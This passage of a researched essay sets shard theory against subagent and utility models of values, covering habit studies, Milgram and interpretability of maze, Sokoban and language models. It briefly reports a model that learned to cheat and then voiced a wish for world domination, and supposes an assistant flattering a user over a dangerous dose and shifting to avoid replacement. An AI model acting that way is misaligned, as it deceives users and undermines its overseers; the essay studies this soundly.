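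After short training, people opened the game only about 12 per cent as often as on the day before, according to estimates from the study's statistical model. The two groups with long training also mostly stopped opening it, but their figures were higher, at about 23 and 28 per cent. De Wit and colleagues had looked for this effect of longer training, but it is fragile. The study's planned statistical model did not fit the data, so the researchers replaced it. Their planned measure of how well each individual adapted showed no real difference, averaging 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training. An exploratory analysis suggested that long training had made some people habitual and left others as flexible as before.

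In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) found habits by looking at when people made mistakes. Participants learned which key to press in each arm of a small maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a second set of rules, marked by an avatar of another colour, which swapped the keys for two of the arms. In the final test, the two avatars appeared in random order, and participants could correct themselves. From about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after an arm appeared, participants who had trained for 600 trials were more likely to make errors that followed the old rules. By two to three seconds, the difference had largely disappeared.

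This preprint helps to reconcile the earlier results. Long practice did strengthen a habit, and slower, goal-directed control then corrected it. A test that records only people's final responses could miss the habit. Suppose an old habit bids for the wrong key with a strength of 3 as soon as the arm appears, and a planner takes a second to bid for the right one with a strength of 5. The person starts with the wrong key and ends with the right one. Both models allow for this sequence, and Sotala's account of phone checking, where slower systems need time to bid against the habit, almost predicts it.

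Research on breaking habits offers a slightly better test. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues in which people made plans to avoid mistakes after an outcome lost its value. Plans tied to a cue, such as "if I see this picture, I will press that key", worked better than plans about the outcome, such as "I will not press for that coin". If a part with a goal were causing the mistakes, we might expect information about the outcome to change what it does. Overriding a circuit that responds to pictures takes another circuit that responds to the same pictures. But in other research, cue-based plans did not break people's smoking habits, and a planning technique that de Wit and colleagues tried in their coin task did not work either.

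### One value signal or several

Ainslie's curve describes how people weigh money now against money later, but it doesn't show whether a single brain process does the weighing. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people while they chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Some regions closely linked to the dopamine system were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one, which sounds like two subagents, each with its own scale of value.

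Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disagreed in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They offered people 20 dollars now or a larger sum later, and estimated from each person's choices how steeply that person discounted delay. To someone whose impatience *k* is 0.02 per day, 40 dollars in 30 days is worth 25 dollars now, so they wait. To someone with a *k* of 0.05, it is worth 16, so they take the 20. Kable and Glimcher found that activity in several of the supposedly impatient regions rose and fell with this personal value, even though the larger sum was always delayed. A system that valued only immediate money should have discounted the later sums more steeply than the person did. This view also explains McClure's result more simply, because immediate money is worth more to anyone who discounts delay, and a region that tracks worth will respond to it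 more.

A planner that adds up bids needs a common currency of this kind, and the regions that Kable and Glimcher studied might carry the total. Subagents that reach a Nash bargain don't need one, and a bargaining model gives us no reason to expect a single signal that tracks the value of every option.

Defenders of subagents have some good replies. Kable and Glimcher calculated value from people's choices, so activity in a region that registered the outcome of any decision process, including bargaining, would match their calculation. Brain scans also average over huge numbers of neurons, which could hide two opposing groups in one region. And some subagents use a common currency, as in Russell and Zimdars's design. The 2007 result counts strongly against a division of the brain into patient and impatient systems, but it is only weak evidence against bargaining in general.

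Shard theory explains a common scale most easily if a single reward signal strengthens all the circuits. Dopamine, the chemical messenger that most theories identify with this signal, has several functions. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats form habits sooner after amphetamine. Drugs that block the D1 type of dopamine receptor reversed this effect, while a drug that blocks the D2 type enhanced it. In rats not given amphetamine, the same drugs did not significantly change sensitivity to devaluation. These results don't show that there is more than one reward signal, because different receptors could respond to the same one.

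Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal*. They trained mice to respond to sounds by moving one way or the other. In one part of the striatum, a structure involved in selecting actions, dopamine signalled how unexpected a movement was, whether or not it led to reward. This signal helped the mice learn stable links between sounds and movements, but they still needed the more familiar reward signal to learn which movements led to reward.

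If human brains work similarly, Pope and Turner's account of learning needs a second process. A person who takes the same route home every day would strengthen the habit by repeating it, even if the walk had stopped being rewarding. The habit's bid would then reflect how often the person had taken the route as well as how much reward it had brought, so it might not be on the same scale as other bids. Shard theory could accommodate this change, but its definition of a shard refers only to reinforcement events, so Pope and Turner would have to specify whether repetition alone counts as one.

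### Obedience in Milgram's conditions

Milgram's studies of the early 1960s varied the situation much more. An experimenter told participants to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. When he was in another room, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When he was in the same room, 16 of 40 did, and when participants had to hold his hand on the shock plate, 12 of 40 did. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth obeyed to the end. When two actors posing as participants refused to continue, 4 of 40 did.

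Shard theory easily explains these numbers, but any theory in which situations matter predicts roughly the same pattern. According to shard theory, seeing someone in pain activates circuits that grew from helping people face to face, and an authority in the room activates circuits that grew from obeying parents and teachers. A subagent theorist can say that one part wants to spare the victim, another fears a confrontation, and distance changes how strongly each one influences the decision. Someone who believes in a single ranking of outcomes can say that it is less unpleasant to disobey an authority over the telephone than in person. None of the three theories predicts that the figure should be 12 rather than 20.

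Shard theory would gain more support if people's histories predicted how they reacted to each change in Milgram's experiment. The theory predicts that people whose parents and teachers had rewarded obedience mainly in person would become much more defiant when the experimenter left the room, while people used to taking orders by telephone would change less. Milgram's conditions were not designed to test this.

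Some participants who received their orders by telephone secretly gave weaker shocks than the experimenter demanded and assured him that they were following instructions. This spared the victim and avoided an argument. It also suggests planning, because few people can have had much practice at this deception, and a circuit that only repeats old tactics would explain it poorly. A planner that receives bids against both pain and confrontation could find this solution, and so could two subagents looking for a compromise.

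Later research has also cast doubt on what the figures measure. The psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from his script to press reluctant participants, and that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. In a later analysis of Milgram's records, she and her colleagues found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Obedience may therefore have varied between conditions partly because participants' beliefs did. If a scream through a wall is easier to doubt than a man struggling in the next chair, obedience could fall because the participant's world model had changed, even if their values and the activation of those values stayed much the same.

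### Would a habit defend itself?

Of these findings, the rats' uneven response to spoiled sugar best distinguishes the models, because it suggests that learning an outcome has become worse can change one action but not another. The effect of context on habits is evidence against a fixed ranking of outcomes, but Sotala's habitual subagents would show it too. Devaluation distinguishes habits from planning, but both models include habits and planning. None of the experiments tests whether a part of the mind will act to protect its goal.

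The gold-digging game could be adapted for this. On a day when the warehouse is full, the game could tell people that it will lock until the next morning unless they change a setting they have never used. More gold would be worthless that day and opening the game would cost money, so they would have no financial reason to prevent the lock. A habit triggered only by boredom or by the icon on the screen would not lead them to prevent it. If people with ten days of training looked for the setting more often than people with three, and enjoyed the game no more, something in them would be acting to keep the digging possible.

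It still might not be a subagent with its own knowledge and plans. A shard that bids for any plan that leads to digging could use the shared planner, as the health shard did outside the sweets aisle. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to show that people keep digging for gold even when other things they know should have stopped them, much as the thirsty rats kept performing the opening action after the sugar had made them ill.

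## What trained networks show

Researchers can record all of an artificial network's activity while it acts, change one number, and run the same situation again, which nobody can do with a person. Chan had suggested that shard theorists start with reinforcement-learning agents small enough to trace. In 2023 a group that Turner supervised published such a study of a network that looks for cheese in mazes.

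### A network with two goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters and chooses each move based on a picture of the maze. During training, it earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

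*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances in each maze, the researchers predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, so its choice of goal depends partly on the layout.

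One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter to a planner that wanted cheese and disliked walking, because it can't go through walls. But a circuit that responds to cheese nearby in the picture would respond even when the cheese was just behind a wall, much as the smell of donuts can tempt someone outside a locked door. The researchers found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese placed in larger or smaller regions.

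The researchers then examined the network's activations about halfway through, where it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations marked the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese.

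Mini and colleagues could also give the network a false location for the cheese. When they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well they could steer it, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and averaged the network's probability of taking each step on the direct path there. This average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A network that took each of ten steps with a probability of 0.647 would follow the whole path without a mistake only about once in 78 attempts, though it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were especially hard to target. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other circuits that track the cheese.

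In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the network much less likely to go for cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. They made a similar edit for the corner. Adding it strengthened the pull towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken that pull. Subtracting the cheese edit and adding the corner edit at the same time produced both effects, so the two pulls seem to be at least partly separate.

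Training on a single reward had therefore produced two goals, and the surroundings helped determine which one the network followed. Shard theory predicts this, but Sotala's habitual subagents would behave the same way. The cheese was also always near the corner during training, so the network never had to choose between them. The edits show where the network represents one of its goals, but not how the later layers turn a location into a route. The cheese circuits are simple shards if those layers merely follow learned rules of thumb, but they supply a goal to a planner if the layers compare possible routes.

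### Modules that researchers built in

Mini and colleagues looked for parts in a network that nobody had deliberately divided. Zack Dulberg and his colleagues at Princeton instead built an agent out of separate parts to see whether the division helped.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated animal with four needs, such as food and water. Each resource is concentrated in a different corner of a grid, and the animal sees only the nine squares around it and its four internal levels. Each level starts at 0.5, has an ideal value of 5, and falls by 0.004 at every step. The animal has 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four levels near the ideal, with no resets.

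One version of the animal was a single learner that earned reward when its overall distance from the ideal levels shrank. The other had four modules, each a separate network with its own reward for one need. This version added up the modules' bids for each move, as in Russell and Zimdars's design. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modular animal had no advantage in size.

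Systems that learn by reinforcement usually begin with a period of random moves, because otherwise they may keep repeating the first behavior that works. The single learner did better with a longer random period. With almost no random moves, the modular animal did at least as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices help the others explore. When the thirst module wins, the animal goes to places the hunger module would not have chosen, and the hunger module learns what is there.

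Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither version had encountered before. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular animal kept them steady.

The reward formula may explain much of this second result. If *d* is the distance of a level from its ideal, the single learner's reward is the fall in √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴). If hunger is 1 away from its ideal and the other levels are at theirs, a meal that fully corrects hunger earns a reward of 1. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its ideal, the same meal earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The hunger module still earns 1, because its reward ignores the other needs. The single learner therefore lost nearly all its reward for looking after the needs it could still meet. A single learner without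 modules would have avoided this problem if its reward had been the sum of the four modules' rewards.

The exploration result is more impressive. Each module learned as if it would control all later moves, a mistake that Russell and Zimdars called the illusion of control. The mistake probably did little harm here because each step of delay halved the weight of a reward, so a reward five steps away counted for only about 3 per cent of its full value. The overconfident parts in Laroche and colleagues' system also played well when they discounted future rewards heavily. Dulberg and colleagues chose their discount rate because it suited the single learner best, so they did not tune it to favour the modules.

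*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), the journal article that followed, reports similar advantages in a variety of environments and finds that modular agents also cope well as the number of needs increases. It suggests that this could explain why people have long described humans as having multiple selves. This is at most a reason why evolution might have favoured separate parts. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates them. Parts can also be useful without having different goals. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents whose modules specialised in different functions learned a navigation task better than agents with weaker specialisation.

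### Planning that nobody built in

The maze study left open whether reinforcement can produce a planner in a network that starts without one. Two studies from 2025 answered this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Both studies examined a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It plays Sokoban about as well as systems with built-in planners, although it has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. It does have a memory, and it repeats its computation several times before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network plans. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting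 their consequences, and acted on them.

To look for plans, the researchers trained small classifiers called probes. For each square of the board, a probe reads 32 numbers from the network's memory and predicts whether the network will push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction it will next do so. Another set of probes predicts the network's own movements. The probes are too simple to solve a puzzle themselves, and they did far better than similar probes that read only the board, so the information had to come from the network.

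Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five turns before its first move.

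The researchers tested whether the network acted on these plans, using 400 levels that each had a short and a long route. In 200 of them the network could walk either route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along either route. Without edits, it took the short route. The researchers then edited its memory to mark the short route as unused and to add the first step of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with randomly initialised probes.

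| Layer edited | Walking, real edit | Walking, random edit | Pushing, real edit | Pushing, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit supplied only the beginning of the detour, so the network had to compute the rest. The effects of the random edits varied greatly, but the real edits worked better than the random ones in every layer.

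Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same type plans. They found 59 channels that store future moves. When they erased the information these channels carried over from earlier turns, the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. When they did the same to the other 37 channels, it solved 10.5 per cent fewer.

Each component of the planner does something simple. Some connections detect a box or a target and start a short piece of route beside it. Others extend a route by one square, or turn a corner when the way ahead is blocked. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. If a box has two possible routes, they inhibit each other until only the slightly stronger one remains, much as the threat system suppresses the hunger system in Sotala's account of the basal ganglia. When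 Taufeeque and colleagues removed the inhibiting connections, both routes stayed active.

This matters to the claim that values are simple heuristics because a heuristic that only repeats old tactics is fairly easy to predict. Someone with a list of the tactics that were rewarded in the past could guess most of what the system will do next. If reinforcement also builds a planner, the system can reach the same goals by routes it has never tried, and the list becomes much less useful for prediction. Pope and Turner expected this, since the baby in their example acquires a planner through reinforcement. The results are more of a problem for anyone who infers from the simplicity of shards that the whole system will remain a set of reflexes.

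They also answer part of the complaint that shard theory never explains how simple rules develop into something like an agent. The Sokoban network builds a search over plans out of local rules, and researchers can identify the connections involved. It isn't an example of negotiation, because all its planning serves a single task.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. The strength of its activations works somewhat like a value for each possible push. But this value differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for each step, because the activations do not weaken on longer routes. The network usually takes a short route because its plans grow at a limited speed, so a shorter plan tends to connect the box to the target first and then suppress the longer one. The researchers used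 this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

A utility function fitted to the network's ordinary choices would include a penalty for extra steps, and would usually predict its behaviour correctly. But the planner takes whichever route it completes first, and no part of it compares the routes' lengths. The network does optimise for getting boxes onto targets, but its apparent preference for short routes is a side effect of how it searches.

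Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because both the game and the network's memory are grids. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network, but they say it is still unclear whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The maze network has two goals but no known planner, while the Sokoban network has a planner but only one goal. A more direct test of the two models would train one network to push red boxes in some levels and blue boxes in others, then give it levels where it can place only one of the two. If both colours used the same path channels, the network would have two values that share a planner, as in shard theory. If each colour had its own channels and its own rules for extending routes, the network's parts would be closer to subagents.

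### One ranking across 500 outcomes

Language models are much harder to trace than Sokoban-playing networks, but they can answer questions about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each sampled pair in both orders and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

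They then looked for one set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)), where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot's mean is 1 higher than another outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. The better one set of utilities fits all the answers, the closer the model comes to having a single ranking of outcomes.

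Larger models fitted better, gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular. Choosing at random for each pair would make a quarter of triples circular, since two of the eight ways to settle three pairs form a circle. The low figure is therefore good evidence of an orderly ranking, at least for questions asked in this way.

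It is much weaker evidence about what produces the ranking. Every question had the same neutral wording and came without a surrounding task or conversation. Shard theory also predicts consistent answers under these conditions, because the same shards should be active each time and the sum of their bids would rank the outcomes. A committee that maximised a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities would be equally consistent. Researchers need to vary the context to distinguish either of these from a single stable utility function.

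The method averages over the order in which two options appear, which can hide the effect of order on the choice. Suppose a model always picks the parrot when it comes first and picks it 60 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 80 per cent, which looks like a fairly strong preference for the parrot. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the average is 50 per cent, and the model looks indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues average deliberately, because they know that answers depend on framing and want to find the underlying preference. But shard theory is about how choices change with context, and averaging removes some of the changes that could test it.

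Wording and answer format raise the same difficulty. If a model's ranking changed when it had to answer "1" or "2" instead of "A" or "B", we should doubt that it has one stable utility function. But this would not show that it has shards unless its training had linked those symbols to different rewards. A change that matched the content of the conversation would be stronger evidence of shards, for instance if outcomes that help animals rose in the ranking after a discussion of a sick dog but not after an equally long discussion of tax.

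Forced choices also can't distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, because a model might pick the parrot half the time in either case. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a small bonus to one option, like the penny in the pizza example.

The method relies mainly on what models say they prefer rather than on how they behave. It can detect whether a model's answers fit one ranking, but unlike the edits to the maze and Sokoban networks, it can't identify the components that produce those answers.

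### Voices in written reasoning

Some language models write long reasoning before they answer, and this text often reads like a conversation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes the model DeepSeek-R1 working on an organic chemistry problem. It objects that the molecule isn't benzene, suggests another possible reaction, and immediately calls that reaction unlikely.

The study counted four conversational behaviours in such texts: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. It also classified social roles, such as disagreeing or giving an opinion. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B showed the conversational behaviours far more often than models trained only to follow instructions.

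These are counts of patterns in text, all of which a single writer can produce. Someone checking their own calculation, for example, may write "but that can't be right." Reward for correct answers could strengthen the habit of objecting to a first idea because that habit catches errors. If so, the disagreeing voice is a learned tactic that certain contexts activate, much like a shard.

The study also used a language model to count the distinct perspectives in each text. This has the same weakness as asking therapy clients to describe their parts, since a judge looking for perspectives is likely to find some. The count is better evidence about the text than about what produced it.

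For the voices to be subagents, the one that objects in the chemistry problem would have to know or want something that the proposing voice doesn't, and this difference would have to last into later problems. Researchers could test this by deleting the objector's lines and letting the model continue. If the objection returned a few sentences later in whichever voice was speaking, the model would have one general habit of checking its work.

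### The assistant as a character

Anthropic's post *The persona selection model* offers another way to divide up a language model. According to the post, a language model first learns to predict text by simulating the many kinds of people and fictional characters who might have written it or appear in it. The post compares the model to an author and describes the AI assistant that users talk to as one of the author's characters.

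When Anthropic trained a model in a way that taught it to cheat, the model also began to express a desire for world domination. It did not do so when the training instructions explicitly asked for the cheating. Anthropic's explanation is that unrequested cheating suggests a malicious character, while cheating on request does not, much as a child can play a bully in a school play without learning to be one.

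Anthropic measured a change in the model's behaviour. The character is an explanation of that change, and researchers can use it to make good predictions without finding a separate agent in the network.

The result fits poorly with the simplest reading of shard theory. If reward only strengthened the tactic that earned it, a model that cheated on its tasks should become more inclined to cheat on similar tasks, but its views on world domination should not change. Pope and Turner can answer that reward strengthens whichever computations contributed to the behaviour, and that a request to cheat changes which ones contribute. But then at least one of those computations must represent something as broad as what sort of character is acting. A shard of that kind would affect behaviour in almost every conversation, whereas a juice shard responds to a specific cue such as a juice pouch.

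A persona resembles a subagent in that its goals can hold across contexts, but it lacks some of a subagent's other properties. An author's characters all draw on what the author knows, so a persona doesn't need its own world model. The characters in this account also don't bargain over what to do next, as committee members would. Anthropic asks how exhaustive the account is, which matters here because an author with its own goals would be a second agent behind the character.

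### A shared workspace

Sotala's model of the mind relies on a workspace through which specialised processes share information. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues reported something similar inside Anthropic's model Claude (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting a plan to go shopping, which people can describe and reason about, with the brain activity that controls posture and breathing.

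The researchers' main tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of an internal activation on what the model eventually writes, across many contexts. If a pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to write about France, it counts as a representation of France that is ready to be put into words, even when the model is writing about something else. The set of all such representations is called the J-space.

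Once the representation of France is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts mostly do not depend on this space.

Outside experts have examined the claim, though not entirely independently. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they discussed the research with one of its authors while it was in progress, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions.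 Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The workspace fits one half of Sotala's model, the shared space, but doesn't show whether parts compete to fill it. The Jacobian lens can find the contents of a shared space by searching for concepts the network could express in words, but it can't show whether a goal-directed part put them there. It could also miss a habit that affects the network's choices without ever becoming something the network could express in words. A lens of this kind might miss Eric's oldest protector, which he can't observe directly.

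Knowledge that many processes can use also fits Pope and Turner's picture of a shared world model. The example of France is only mild evidence for this, because no part of the model would gain by withholding the name of a capital. A better example would involve a conflict, such as a user who asks for an honest opinion of a bad poem but obviously hopes for praise. Researchers could check whether concepts related to honesty and to kindness both enter the workspace before the model answers, and whether suppressing either one changes the reply. If a suppressed concept kept returning by new routes, as a manager in Sotala's robot keeps finding other things to vote for, researchers would have some reason to suspect that a part with its own goal was putting it there.

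## Predicting how an AI's values will develop

Most of the networks in those experiments had already finished training, so the results show what the networks pursued then but give little evidence of what they might pursue later. A system's values can change through further training, in situations its training never covered, or through its own reasoning about its goals. The AXRP interview with Pope opened with the question of whether this leads to an AI that ruthlessly pursues one consistent goal or to one with a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate.

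### Unfamiliar situations

Suppose developers reward an assistant for honesty when it answers medical questions and for tact when it comments on people's writing. A user then asks for comments on a patient leaflet they wrote that recommends a dangerous dose.

If the assistant's values are circuits, its reply depends on how strongly the request activates each one. Suppose that, when fully active, the honesty circuit has a strength of 4 and the tact circuit a strength of 2. The request looks mostly like a writing task, so it activates honesty to 30 per cent and tact to 90 per cent. Tact outweighs honesty by 1.8 to 1.2, and the assistant praises the layout. If the user adds that a nurse will hand out the leaflet tomorrow, and this raises the activation of honesty to 60 per cent, honesty outweighs tact by 2.4 to 1.8. Small changes in wording could therefore flip such an assistant's behaviour.

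If the assistant's values belong to parts with stable goals, the goals of accuracy and tact both apply to the leaflet, however the user words the request. A part whose goal is for patients to have correct information can work out that the leaflet will reach them. The parts' relative influence can still change. For example, the part that favours tact could gain influence once the assistant learns that bad ratings will get the assistant replaced.

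The network that went for either the cheese or the corner, depending on the maze, was a small-scale patchwork, but it had no known planner. Once shards influence a planner, they can also pursue a goal in new surroundings, so the two predictions become more similar as a system learns to plan.

### How planning shards might gain control

According to Chan, shard theorists expect the more agentic shards to end up in control. He means shards that pursue a specific goal strategically in every context, while the others are little more than reflexes. For example, a health shard may lead someone to avoid a sweet shop. Nothing then activates the sweets shard, so the person buys no sweets and no reward strengthens it. Rewards in other situations keep strengthening the health shard, so it slowly gains influence. In artificial networks, training methods that shrink little-used connections might speed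 this up.

Chan illustrates the process with his exponential rule for choosing between bids. If the two shards start equally strong, the person follows the sweets shard half the time. Even if the sweets shard stays as strong as it was, the person follows it only about 5 per cent of the time once the health shard leads by 3, and less than 1 per cent once the lead reaches 5.

For this to happen, some shards must first start to steer by predicted results. *RL training processes create actors, not graders* gives a reason to expect this. Shards tend to steer towards whatever brought reward before, and they do this best when they respond to how the agent's choices bring it about. Reward should therefore favour shards that use predictions over shards that react only to what is in view.

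The agent also needs some control over the situations it meets. A person can walk home by another street, but the maze network had to take whichever maze the researchers gave it. Similarly, if developers train a language model on a fixed set of questions, its planning shards could not weaken other shards by avoiding the situations that would strengthen them. An agent that learns by carrying out long tasks has far more room to do this. The shard that causes the avoidance also needs its own source of reward. A health shard that keeps a person away from sugar cuts off the reward from sugar, so it will be strengthened only if something else, such as praise or feeling well, brings reward.

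Chan thinks that if shard theory is right, an agent's shards should on average become more agentic as the agent becomes more coherent. He is unsure how this would happen, but one shard might crowd out the rest, or the shards might merge and reconcile. A reader asked why any shards would survive if the more agentic ones win, since a full agent should beat them all. Another reader answered that there is no separate agent to take over, because the shards together do the planning, evaluating and acting.

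Chan also thinks that training on thousands of varied tasks may favour a system that pursues some representation of reward itself. When an AI trains on a few tasks, many features of the world accompany reward, as the top-right corner did in the mazes, but few features accompany it every time across thousands of varied tasks. One reader objected that programmers don't want this and will design the training to avoid it. Chan replied that the programmers would need a second measure to decide when the training had gone well, and would then be selecting for systems that score highly on both measures.

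If planning shards gain control, a mind can begin as circuits and end up with something close to subagents. The health shard might start as a reflex that turns the person away from a bad smell, and later plan routes that avoid the sweets aisle. The right model of a system's values could therefore depend on how far it is through training.

Avoidance can also protect shards from value drift, which in shard theory means a large change in the relative influence of the shards that everyday situations activate. Grietzer, one of the researchers on the maze study, describes a simpler protection in *peligrietzer's shortform*. Suppose someone tries ketamine before studying mathematics, and the rewarding experience strengthens their tendency to do it again. They also learn that ketamine harms their studying, and an established shard opposes that harm. A single reward strengthens the tendency only slightly,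 so the shard's opposition outweighs it and they become less likely to take ketamine before studying again. This protection requires a world model but no theory of one's own learning. It might fail if the first reward is very large or the harm takes months to appear.

### How reflection might merge values

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis tries to explain how a collection of heuristics could turn into a few general goals. He starts with a trained agent whose heuristics each watch one part of its world model and recommend actions. Together they do much better than chance, but the environment is too complicated for fixed rules. Training therefore adds a general search, which takes a description of a desired situation and looks for actions that would bring it about.

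Ruthenis thinks training is unlikely to point this search directly at reward, because training makes small changes that each have to improve performance. The heuristics contain knowledge about what works that is not in the world model, so an agent that suddenly ignored them would do worse. Instead, the heuristics at first determine which problems the search works on. They also interfere with the search, as fear does when it keeps someone from even considering a plan.

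The agent can then use search to study its heuristics. It observes when each one is active, imagines other situations, and infers what result the heuristic tends to produce. For example, it might interpret a set of rules for moving chess pieces as an attempt to win. The agent then combines these inferred goals into more general ones, a step Ruthenis calls value compilation.

The main example is a vain man who grew up rich and likes expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he decides that he really values signs of high status. He would then happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. The merged value has replaced the ones it came from. Other values, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma, stay separate because nothing connects them.

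Agents can also split a merged value back into its parts. For example, someone's wish to smoke may conflict with their wish to be healthy. If the wish to smoke turns out to combine a need to relax with a desire to look cool, they might satisfy both with a stylish fidget toy instead.

The order in which values merge affects the values that result. Ruthenis imagines a person who likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them, and is afraid to be near one. In a country with few spiders, the two likings merge into a general fondness for spiders before the fear has much chance to appear. When the person moves somewhere with many spiders, they may treat the fear as an obstacle to something they value. If all three had been active from the start, the person might have settled on finding spiders interesting but unpleasant.

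Adding up strengths does not fully explain this, because two likings outweigh one fear in either order. The merger must also have widened the likings into a fondness for spiders in general, which might lead someone to hold a spider when a taste for photographs would not.

Ruthenis expects some heuristics to have an advantage because they intervene in reflection itself. For example, a person may refuse to follow any line of thought that ends in hating their friends, which protects the friendships from a clever argument. A habit of folding blankets in a certain way isn't protected in this way, so although it may count as a tiny value, it will have hardly any influence on the result of reflection.

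He also expects some AI systems to differ from people. When a person lives by a merged value, reward strengthens it, and the older values may die out. An AI that stops learning after training keeps its original heuristics unchanged and holds its merged values only as conclusions it has reasoned its way to. If it later finds a mistake, it can go back to the heuristics and merge them again. Its final values might then depend less on the order of its experiences, though they would still come from the heuristics it had after training.

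Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect values to merge extensively. Conflicting goals waste effort, checking a long list of goals is slow, and general goals offer more guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. The first reason depends on the disputed claim that an agent that avoids waste will have a single utility function. The others seem stronger, but they are reasons to expect fewer, broader values rather than only one.

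Ngo is more doubtful that AIs will go as far in organising their values, and expects that they may do it much less than people do. In *Value systematization*, he points out that people's drive to organise their values is strong in morality but weak in food, where hardly anyone looks for a principle behind their tastes.

### Conserving goals and systematising them

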